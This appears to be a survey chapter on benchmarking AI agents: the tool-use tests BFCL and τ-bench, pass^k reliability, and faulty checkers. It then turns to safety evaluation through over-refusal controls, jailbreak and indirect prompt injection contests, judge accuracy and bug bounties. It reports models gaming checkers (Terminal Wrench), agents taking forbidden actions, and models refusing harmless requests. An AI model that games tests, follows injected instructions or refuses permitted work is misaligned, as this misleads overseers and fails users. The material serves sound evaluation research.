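| Decide whether to use a tool | No suitable tool | Ana wants to renew a prescription | Explain that it cannot do this |
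| Choose the tool | A similar tool | A second tool books video calls | Use the tool for visits in person |
| Fill in the arguments | A missing argument | Ana does not name a day | Ask which day she wants |
| Fill in the arguments | A changed interface | The tool now expects the month before the day | Write the date in the new order |
| Read the result | A misleading error message | Someone has just taken the slot, but the tool returns "patient not found" | Look Ana up before registering her again |
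| Keep track of state | An earlier change | Ana moves her visit to Thursday, then cancels it | Cancel Thursday's visit |
| Obey the operator's rules | A rule against the request | New patients must book by phone, and Ana is new | Refuse and tell her to phone |

A model that never called a tool could do well on the rows where the right response is to explain, ask or refuse. It would fail the control item, so testers need results on both those rows and the control.

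In a real conversation these steps follow one another, so a wrong booking at the end does not show which step failed. Testers can score the steps separately, as in T-Eval, a test set that *TinyLLM* (2025) describes, which has scores for planning, retrieving tools and reviewing results, among others.

### The Berkeley leaderboard

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used public ranking of models on tool use, which developers also call function calling. In its simpler items, a model gets a request and descriptions of some tools, then writes the call it would make. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) lists the leaderboard's categories, which include choosing among several tools, making several calls at once and recognising that no tool is relevant.

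The leaderboard's checker breaks each call into its function name, arguments and values (an abstract syntax tree) and compares these parts with a stored answer. Comparing the text directly would reject harmless differences, such as the order of named arguments in `book(day="Tuesday", hour=10)` and `book(hour=10, day="Tuesday")`, which are the same call. The checker also compares the type of each value, so the text "10" in place of the number 10 counts as an error.

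This check works for thousands of tools because none of them has to run. But it cannot show what a model does after the call, such as whether it notices an error message. According to Salesforce, which worked with the Berkeley team on an audio version, the benchmark's second version added thousands of tools and prompts from hobbyists and companies, and the third added tasks with several turns and steps. The project notes in G-REPA's *bfcl_eval* announce a fourth version in July 2025, with web searches that require several linked steps.

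Patil and colleagues found that the best models were very good at single calls, but that memory, changing decisions and long tasks remained difficult. A high score on single calls is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant would handle a whole conversation.

### Whole conversations in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent on 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. A second language model plays a customer who talks to the agent and follows instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has tools for reading and changing a database, and a document with the company's rules.

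In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. The shop's rules allow a return or an exchange on the same order, but not both. The customer is told to ask about both options and choose whichever saves more money. The agent passes if the return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

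GPT-4o, the best model in the experiment, failed 40 of the 115 shop tasks in one set of runs. Yao and colleagues read all 40 conversations, traced four failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, and sorted the other 36 by cause.

| Cause | Share of the 36 failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument or wrong information | 55% | The agent chose the wrong lamp from a large stock |
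| Wrong decision | 25% | It exchanged one item at once, although the rules allowed only one exchange for the whole order |
| Request only partly completed | 19% | It checked one order for a wrong address and ignored the customer's others |

The researchers removed the written rules to see how much the agents relied on them. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop and from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so a model can do well there without reading them carefully. The airline's rules on baggage and cancellations are harder to guess. GPT-3.5, an older model, lost only about one point at the airline, so it had probably made little use of the rules.

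### Newer versions and their scores

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, sells customer-service agents. In June 2025 it released τ²-bench, in which the customer also has tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) uses a telecom company's technical support as its setting, so the agent may have to talk a customer through changes to a phone. Some tasks were also run without a customer as a control, which helps separate communication problems from reasoning problems. Performance dropped significantly when the agent had to work through the customer.

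τ³-bench followed in March 2026. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks for the shop, the airline, the telecom company and a new bank. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, explain the bank's 97 tasks, in which the agent has to search 698 documents for the rules. It also has to find many of its tools there, because 51 of them appear only in the documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it instead.

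GPT-5.2 had the best result at release, completing 25.5% of tasks. Shi and colleagues then removed the need to search by giving models the necessary documents directly. The best result rose only to 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5, so applying the rules was a large part of the difficulty.

Scores have since risen. In independent tests for Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The order of these three means very little, because sampling error alone is about ±10 points on 97 tasks, and first and third place differ by less than one task. The leading models still fail about half the tasks.

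τ³-bench also includes a voice version of existing tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports success rates of 31% to 51% for three companies' voice agents with clean audio and no interruptions. With background noise, accents, poor connections and interruptions, they fell to 26% to 38%. The same agents did the same kind of work in both conditions, so the sound and the interruptions are the likely cause. Many calls failed at the start, when the agent misheard a name or email address and could not identify the customer. Text models reached about 54% without step-by-step reasoning and 85% with it, but they are different models, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of speech.

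*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark in the family, has a coding agent build a customer-service agent. The coding agent works with a company's records, its existing software and a simulated client. The agent it builds then serves simulated customers that the coding agent has not seen. The coding agents searched the records superficially, hardly communicated with the client and tended to deliver the first design that ran.

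### Sets built around one stressor

A τ-bench task combines many difficulties, so researchers have also built narrower tests. One of these is When2Call, whose items require a model to choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and using no tool, according to the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026).

*ReIn* (2026) adapts τ-bench to test two kinds of difficult request: ambiguous ones, such as those where "it" could refer to more than one thing, and ones that ask for an action or option the tools do not support. The set has 588 opening contexts from 98 sessions, each checked by two model judges and a person. For each context, every agent starts from the same three messages and then continues the conversation with a simulated customer. This ensures that all agents meet the difficulty in identical words, which a free conversation would not guarantee.

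*CAST* (2026) uses τ-trait, which keeps the format of τ-bench but stresses the agent by varying the simulated customer's personality, and adds telecom and telehealth tasks. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) studies controlled changes to the tool interfaces that agents use.

Misleading error messages would be easy to add to an existing set. In τ-bench, an agent that enters a payment method missing from the customer's profile gets the message "payment not found". A tester could keep this item as the control and make a second version in which the message is about the delivery address. Any difference in recovery would then come from the message.

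### Succeeding every time

A customer-service agent handles the same kind of request thousands of times, so a company needs to know how consistently it succeeds. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k separate attempts at a task.

If a tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes, and the tester averages it over all tasks. With 9 successes in 10 runs and k = 8, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and 9 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 20%.

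An estimate from ten runs can seem low, because an agent with a 90% chance of success passes eight independent attempts in a row 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). But the same agent will sometimes succeed in all ten runs, which gives an estimate of 100%. Over many sets of ten runs, the estimates average to the true 43%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would give an average of about 55%, which is too high.

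Two agents with the same average success can differ greatly in consistency, as these invented cases show.

| How the agent performs | Average success | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

A company could safely use the agent in the last row if it knew which tasks to send to a person, but the agent in the first row might fail at any time.

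GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Newer models show the same pattern on the bank tasks. No model scored above 25.5% on average. If the tasks had been equally hard, pass^4 would have been at most 0.4%, but the best pass^4 was 13.4%.

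Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work such as coding, where programmers can run tests to find a good attempt among several, but not tasks such as cancelling a customer's flight, where an airline cannot make several attempts and keep the best one.

### Long chains of calls

Accumulated errors matter more as the number of tool calls grows. The bank tasks need 9.5 calls on average and up to 33. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 95% of calls right would complete 33 calls without a mistake only 18% of the time, compared with 72% for an agent that gets 99% right.

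If a search returns the wrong customer, the agent can search again, but changes to the database are harder to undo. The τ-bench shop allows only one exchange per delivered order, so an agent that exchanges a lamp too early cannot add a chair later.

If every bank task had the average length, about 87% accuracy per call would produce an overall score near 25%. But independent errors on tasks of equal length would also make pass^4 close to zero, and the best model's pass^4 was far higher. Differences in length could explain part of that, since an agent has few chances to make an error on a task with one call. Some tasks probably also contain a rule that an agent either always understands or always misreads.

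Plotting success against task length can help separate these explanations. Yao and colleagues did this for the shop and found that tasks with more database changes were harder. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to such work because its long conversations let testers measure how errors accumulate across turns.

### Checking the final result

Agents can reach the same correct result in many ways. For example, an agent may look up a customer's order before or after asking for a postcode. A checker that required one exact sequence of calls would mark some correct work as wrong, so τ-bench compares only the final database with the required one.

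The comparison is fair only if the answer key contains every acceptable result. Yao and colleagues made sure each task had only one. If a customer didn't care which card received a refund, two different databases would be correct, so the researchers added a preference to the instructions. They then ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and reread every task on which it never or rarely succeeded, in case the task was faulty.

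The checker also has to look for unwanted changes. The τ-bench checker compares the whole database, so an agent fails if it returns the right bottle and also cancels another order. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that the checker in OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, could miss such changes because it examines only the parts relevant to the task.

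Even a complete comparison of databases misses some rule violations. The shop's agent must get the customer's confirmation before making a return, but if it skips this step, the final database is the same and the agent still passes.

### An agent that does nothing

Some airline tasks test whether the agent refuses a request, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the original. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that did nothing, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. Another agent, which printed all the data it could find, passed 40% and 9.6%, because some tasks only required a short text such as "4" somewhere in the reply.

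The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 model configurations on the same 50 airline tasks. The table compares some of its results with those of the two trivial agents and the original GPT-4o result.

| Agent | Airline tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44% |
| Prints all the data | 40% |
| Does nothing | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 35% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 30% |
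| o3, medium reasoning | 20% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% |

At least seven of the 14 configurations scored below the agent that did nothing. The harness may have lowered some of their scores. Still, a model that scores below 38% must have failed some tasks that required no action, most likely by making a change that the rules forbade.

The agent that does nothing passes the same 19 tasks every time, so its pass^8 is also 38%. A ranking by pass^8 alone could therefore place it above agents that serve customers.

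The refusal tasks are still worth keeping because an airline needs an agent that turns down improper refunds. Testers can report them separately from the 31 tasks that require a change or an answer, where doing nothing scores zero. They can also turn each refusal task into a minimal pair by adding a control item with a refundable ticket, so that an agent must refuse one refund and process the other to get the pair right.

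Zhu and colleagues reviewed ten popular agent benchmarks, including τ-bench. In seven, the checker could score a result incorrectly, and in seven, an agent could pass without the ability the benchmark was meant to test or fail despite having it. They recommend publishing a trivial agent's score with every benchmark.

Sierra has since corrected many of the original tasks, using outside audits, including one at Amazon. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports more than 75 fixes to the shop and airline tasks, so scores from before and after the fixes are not directly comparable. Two reviewers who had not written the bank tasks completed each one by hand, using only the listed documents and tools. After the experiments, Shi and colleagues reread the runs to look for unintended shortcuts.

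### Checking the simulated customer

When a model plays the customer, its mistakes may be counted as the agent's failures. In τ-bench, one simulated customer who wanted a particular lamp accepted the agent's wrong suggestion without checking it. A real customer might do the same, so this could count as a fair test. It would be harder to justify counting a failure against the agent if it happened because the simulated customer invented an order number or ended the conversation early.

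*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, sorts the simulated customer's errors by type. In one group of airline tests in five languages, the two most common errors in every language were invented information and inconsistent behaviour. Premature endings also occurred in all five.

A simulated customer's mistakes can also help the agent. Shi and colleagues warn that many simulated customers give away what will happen later in the conversation, so they wrote rules for the important moments in the bank tasks. In one task, the customer mentions finding a card in a jacket pocket only after the agent has frozen all three cards. Barres and Dong instead limit their telecom customer by tying its behaviour to its own tools and to what it can observe.

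Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4, while *MAD-OPD* used Claude Opus 4.6. A tester who compares two agents should give both the same simulated customer, then repeat some tasks with a different one to see whether the result holds.

### Checkers that accept unfinished work

Running an agent that does nothing reveals only a checker's simplest faults. To find others, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, took 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and told models to satisfy each task's checker without doing the work. More than 40,000 attempts produced 395 suspect tasks, and further attempts confirmed 331 of them, or about 18% of the original 1,860.

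In the later attempts, the models satisfied the checker without doing the work 3,632 times, did the work properly 1,216 times and failed 1,441 times. These counts measure the quality of the checkers, not how often a model would cheat in ordinary use, because the researchers had told the models to look for a way around each task. The 18% could be too low, since a longer search might find more faulty checkers.

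### No known bounty for ordinary failures

It is unclear whether anyone has paid a bounty for ordinary tool-use failures. None of the bounties described in earlier sections covered them. The two Gray Swan contests paid for failures by agents with tools, but only when participants caused the failures by attacking the agents.

A bounty for tool-use failures could pay contributors for tasks that the target model usually fails. Each task would include a starting database, a customer's request and the required final database. Organisers would need to run the task several times, because a single failure may be chance, and check that a person can complete it with the same tools. Contributors would have a reason to write vague requests, which make agents fail easily, so reviewers would have to confirm that the request and the rules allow only the stated result. If the required result was an unchanged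 database, organisers could also ask for a matching request that the agent should carry out.

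## Safety

A safety failure is an output or action that breaks a stated rule against harm, unlike an ordinary error such as booking the wrong appointment. Suppose a clinic's rule lets its assistant show patients only their own medical records. The assistant fails if Ana persuades it to show her Ben's record. If the rule also let doctors see their patients' records, and Ana were Ben's doctor, the same reply would be correct. A tester therefore has to write down the rule before counting failures.

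People can give a model conflicting instructions, so the rule must also settle whose instructions count. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, set out the order that OpenAI wants its models to follow, called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's own system message comes first, then the developer of the application, then the user, and last any text that a tool returns, such as a web page. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the replies that satisfy source i. Going down the order, the model keeps

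Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ,

unless that set is empty, in which case Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. Suppose a developer forbids a chatbot to reveal a PIN. A user who asks for an answer in French should get one, because a reply can be in French and leave out the PIN. A user who asks for the PIN should not, because no reply can both reveal it and keep it secret. A short program can detect most failures of this rule by searching the reply for the PIN.

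For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use data sets for red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They also compared four widely used sets and found that each defined harm differently. One relies on human preferences, another on a standard list of categories such as violence and self-harm. Most such sets are in English and come from institutions in richer countries. A low failure rate on a set therefore covers only the harms its builders included.

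### Harmless requests that look harmful

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a set that contains only forbidden requests. To catch this, the set also needs control items, which are harmless requests that look like forbidden ones. The clinic's assistant should show Ana her own record, and a chatbot should explain how to kill a frozen program. XSTest, a test set from 2023, combines harmless questions of this kind with unsafe ones for contrast. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example from chemistry, in which its model Claude should help with college homework but not with making chemical weapons.

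Guo and colleagues built similar controls for the instruction hierarchy. In some, the developer's message states that the password is not confidential, so a model fails if it refuses to reveal it. They then trained GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, with and without such tasks.

| Training | Attacks resisted | Harmless tasks done | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With harmless lookalikes | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
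| Without them | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |

The model trained without lookalikes did slightly better on both safety measures, so a tester who measured only safety would have chosen it. But it refused many more harmless requests.

A model that passes one set of lookalikes may still make mistakes on others. The full training raised the model's score from 79% to 100% on harmless tasks resembling those in its training, but its score on harmless tasks from Tensor Trust, a set that other researchers built, went from 91% to 90%.

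### Three contests and the test sets they produced

Most large collections of safety failures come from contests in which people attack models for money or points. Three examples are Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming Challenge, its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and a game called Gandalf Agent Breaker. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the security company Lakera AI, used the game to collect attacks for *Breaking Agent Backbones*. Players attacked ten simulated agents and moved up a level when an attack scored more than 75 out of 100.

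| | Agent Red Teaming | Gandalf Agent Breaker | Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 947 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 7 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 194,331 unique attacks | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 10,935 | 8,648 |
| Attacks kept for testing | 4,700 | 210 | 2,679 |

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Its 44 scenarios covered leaks of private information, forbidden content, forbidden actions, and agents adopting goals that conflicted with their safety rules. In one scenario, participants had to persuade a shopping assistant to buy a gun even though it had been told that its customer was 14. Participants could write to the agent directly or use indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent would read.

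All the attacks in the Arena were indirect. Dziemian and colleagues used 18 scenarios with ordinary tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The conditions favoured the attackers, who saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked providers to switch off the extra filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs. A real attacker would usually know less and face more defences, but may have several turns to succeed, while participants had only one.

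The organisers of the three contests chose attacks for their test sets in different ways. Bazinska and colleagues reran every successful attack on all seven models and averaged each attack's scores. They then kept the seven attacks with the highest averages for each combination of ten agents and three levels of defence, 210 in all. Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, and the Agent Red Teaming organisers did much the same with a limit of five. The Gandalf set therefore favours attacks that work on many models, while the Arena's set includes many that work only on the weaker ones. As a result, the same model could do much worse on the Gandalf set than on the Arena's.

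The Gandalf attacks also show how much a few strong items matter. The 210 attacks averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the attacks that the researchers published. The researchers kept the strongest attacks private, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from training their models to pass the test. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on the open model Qwen that had failed on every closed model, and gave the full collection to government institutes in Britain and the United States. Keeping a test set secret makes it useful for longer, but outsiders cannot check it for faulty items.

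The contests gave mixed results on whether step-by-step reasoning makes models safer. Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models and found that reasoning usually made them less vulnerable, except for the smallest ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, reports that reasoning helped one Claude model slightly and made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini. The two contests used different models and attacks, so each result could be right for its own conditions.

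### Attempts, sessions and behaviours

An attack success rate can be a share of attempts, sessions or behaviours. A behaviour is one forbidden action or output that participants try to obtain. If someone tries to obtain one behaviour in a single session and succeeds only on the tenth attempt, the rate is 10% of attempts but 100% of sessions and behaviours. The table gives several rates for each Gray Swan contest. The attempt and submission rates can be calculated from the totals.

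| Contest | Denominator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Attempts | 3.4% |
| Agent Red Teaming | Sessions | 12.7% on average |
| Agent Red Teaming | Behaviours, for each model | 100% |
| Injection Arena | Attempts | 3.2% |
| Injection Arena | Submissions for judging | 12.8% |
| Injection Arena | Behaviours, for each model | 35% to 100% |

The 12.7% and 12.8% figures measure different things, so their similarity does not show that the results agree. A session can contain many attempts, while participants in the Arena submitted an attempt for judging only after seeing the agent's response. The two rates per attempt measure more similar things but are still not comparable, because most attacks in the Arena had to both cause harm and leave no trace in the agent's reply.

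The share of target behaviours that attackers elicit at least once depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5%, that is 5% after ten attempts and 92% after 500. Attackers in a long contest can therefore elicit most behaviours even if nearly every attempt fails.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the Arena, show why both rates are useful. It faced about 12,000 attempts on 37 behaviours, or roughly 324 for each, and 0.5% of them succeeded. If the attempts had been evenly spread and the behaviours equally hard, participants would have broken about 80% of the behaviours, but they broke only 13, or 35%. Either the model's weaknesses or the participants' attempts must have been concentrated in some scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least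 robust model, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and participants broke all 37 behaviours.

Attacks in the finished test sets succeed more often, because each has already worked on some model. With one attack per behaviour from the Agent Red Teaming set, models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models failed on close to 100%. These figures measure the success of reused attacks, so they are not comparable to the 3.4% success rate for all attempts during the contest.

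### Uneven effort and late arrivals

Even with the same denominator, a contest compares models fairly only if they face a similar mix of attacks. In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. Suppose two equally robust models both have these rates. If indirect attacks make up a quarter of the sessions on one model and half of the sessions on the other, the overall attack success rates will be 11% and 16%.

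The Arena had a similar problem because DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Meta's SecAlign could not process images and so took no part in the computer-screen scenarios. Those scenarios raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall attack success rate, since 16.2% of attack attempts against it succeeded there, compared with 8.9% in scenarios with ordinary tools. It would still have ranked last without them, but by a smaller margin.

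Adding a model late can distort its score in either direction. Suppose two models are equally robust, so that beginners succeed in 1% of their attempts on each and practised attackers in 5%. The first is available from the start and faces 10,000 attempts from each group, so its attack success rate is 3%. The second joins halfway and faces only practised attackers, so its rate is 5%. But attackers also have less time to break every behaviour on the late model, so it could look better on that measure. The Agent Red Teaming organisers warn that joining late may have inflated the rate for OpenAI's o3. In the Arena, GPT-5.1 joined for the second main wave, and its results cover only that wave.

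Dziemian and colleagues argue that uneven effort does not explain the main differences between models, because the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. But the number of attackers is weak evidence of their skill, and a model that happened to attract two of the Arena's few most successful participants could look weaker than one that did not. In Gandalf Agent Breaker, the organisers randomly assigned each player to one model for all levels, so players couldn't choose an easy model. With seven models, though, chance could still give one more experts than another.

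### Who decides that an attack worked

A program can judge an attack reliably when the forbidden act is a tool call. For example, if an agent must not delete a file, the program checks for a call that deletes it. The Arena used such a check in 39 of its 41 scenarios. A program cannot easily detect whether an agent's reply reveals what it has done, so in 34 scenarios a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. An attack passed if every score was above 7. The organisers based this threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

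The second condition, which concerns the model's reply, changes the comparison between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met this condition, which gives the reported 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of the harmful actions met it, so its reported 0.5% implies harmful actions in about 2% of attempts. Gemini was about 17 times as vulnerable as Claude by the contest's definition, but only about eight times as vulnerable if any harmful action counts, which is the relevant comparison for a company concerned about the action itself.

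In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, human appeals corrected only some of the automated judge's mistakes. *IH-Challenge* avoids model judges by using only rules that a Python program can check, such as whether a reply contains a forbidden word. Guo and colleagues tested each program on replies that should pass and replies that should fail, then reviewed the tasks by hand. These checks give reliable verdicts, but they exclude most questions about dangerous advice, because judging those replies requires understanding the text.

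*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that model judges can do badly on such text. The researchers ran five kinds of automated attack on four open models and used one judge, StrongREJECT, to pick out the harmful outputs. People then rated 6,642 of the flagged outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or above counted as harmful. Only 1,437 outputs, or 22%, were rated harmful. The paper prints the percentages the wrong way round, as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but its counts support the 22% figure, as does its statement that high ratings were rarer than low ones.

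Four other judges then classified a selection of 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful. Their accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. On some requests nearly all of them were wrong, so a vote among several judges would not have solved the problem.

The title's comparison applies only to outputs that one judge had already flagged, which excludes most plain refusals, the outputs any judge can recognise. A judge can therefore agree with people on almost all outputs and still overstate how often an attack succeeds. Suppose an evaluation produces 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are plain refusals and 50 are flagged, 11 of them correctly. If the judge is right about all the refusals, its overall accuracy is 96%, but it reports a success rate of 5%, more than four times the true rate of 1.1%.

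False alarms matter most when an attack makes many attempts and needs only one success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, a set of 1,000 harmless outputs has a 63% chance of producing at least one apparent success. In one comparison, the researchers corrected each attack's success rate for false alarms, and the attack that had looked best fell to last place. They advise collecting several flagged outputs for each request. If each has a 22% chance of being a real failure and the judge's errors are independent, five flagged outputs have about a 71% chance of including at least one real failure.

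Human raters judged whether the model complied, whether or not its instructions would have worked, so the study doesn't measure real danger. They also did not label the outputs that StrongREJECT had classified as safe, so the number of harmful outputs it missed is unknown. The models and judges were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may do better.

The researchers also propose keeping only the 41 of 100 requests that the judges assessed most accurately, which raised average accuracy from 57% to 70% (one caption gives 53% rather than 57%). This smaller test would be easier to score, but it would provide little evidence about harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda.

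### What companies pay for

Many companies pay for reports of security flaws all year, whereas contests last a few weeks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, up to August 2025. They found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw and only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI. The table counts the policies that explicitly accepted or excluded certain types of flaw. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its safety rules.

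| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

The companies gave practical reasons for these exclusions. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Meta excluded problems that nobody could reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded those it could not fix directly. These reasons are sensible for a programme that pays for repairable flaws, but they mean that a short list of rewarded reports does not show how often a model gives harmful answers.

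Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% promised some legal protection to people who test in good faith, compared with 18% of policies that did not. Some capable people will not take part without that promise.

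### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI run separate bounties for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines these as general techniques that reliably make a model break its rules whatever the request. Universal jailbreaks matter more than single failures because each one gives access to many kinds of harmful help. Both companies have focused their bounties on jailbreaks that could elicit help with biological and other weapons.

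In its first test of this kind, Anthropic protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that block harmful questions and answers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that nobody won the $15,000 prize.

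In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public jailbreak challenge with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats and that four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another did so with a nearly universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced another bounty, for classifiers the company had not yet released. Its continuing programme covers released systems and accepts reports of jailbreaks that are already public. In May 2026, Anthropic closed its separate channel for security vulnerabilities and directed people reporting them to its bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

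OpenAI's bounties have used a similar test, and their terms have changed several times.

| Model and date | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, September 2025 | Ten answers with one prompt | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Five answers with one prompt | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biosafety questions | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several prompts. Adding questions makes the challenge much harder. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of working on each question gets through five questions 33% of the time but ten only 11% of the time. The programmes for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also allowed smaller awards for partial success, so an unclaimed top prize does not mean every answer stayed blocked.

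OpenAI selects participants from those who apply. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required them to keep all prompts, outputs, findings and communications confidential. There are good reasons not to publish a working way to get help with biological weapons, but the terms also cover the findings. It is unclear whether anyone has won a top reward. OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward in July 2026 when it turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, but it may have done so because nobody had won, because someone had, or because it wanted more people to apply.

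### What an unclaimed bounty shows

If nobody wins a prize, either the system is hard to break or too few people tried hard enough. The number of attempts per success is a better measure of robustness because it accounts for effort. Guo and colleagues recorded attempts and successes when they paid 127 remote workers across the United States to attack three versions of GPT-5 Mini. Each worker got ten assignments, each combining one version with a different type of task.

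Workers received base pay, and the prize for each combination was $30 for every worker assigned to it. Usually 17 people worked on the same combination, so those who succeeded shared $510. Harder tasks therefore paid more per winner, and workers had a reason not to share their methods. The last column of the table shows total attempts divided by total successes, which we calculated from the published averages.

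| Version | Tasks attacked | Tasks broken | Average attempts per task | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 271 | 36.2% | 33 | about 90 |
| After safety training | 265 | 11.7% | 52 | about 450 |
| After safety training, with a second model checking replies | 268 | 7.1% | 43 | about 610 |

After the training, workers broke about a third as many tasks, and each success took about five times as many attempts. The share of tasks broken understates the improvement because workers tried longer on the trained model. Guo and colleagues give success rates per attempt of 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.2%, which correspond to about 67, 250 and 500 attempts per success. They may have averaged the rates for individual tasks, which gives more weight to quick successes. By either calculation, the trained model was several times as hard to break.

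The same figures show that whether anyone wins a prize depends heavily on how many people try. There were only 19 types of task, so the 265 "tasks" are probably individual assignments, about 14 for each type. If each worker has an independent 11.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 14 succeeds is 82%.

A long run of failed attempts to break a system can rule out that it is weak, but can't prove that it is strong. If a success takes 90 attempts on average, 1,000 independent attempts will almost never all fail. If it takes 450, all 1,000 will fail about 11% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures and repeat bad ideas, so a count of attempts should be reported with the number of people and the hours they spent.

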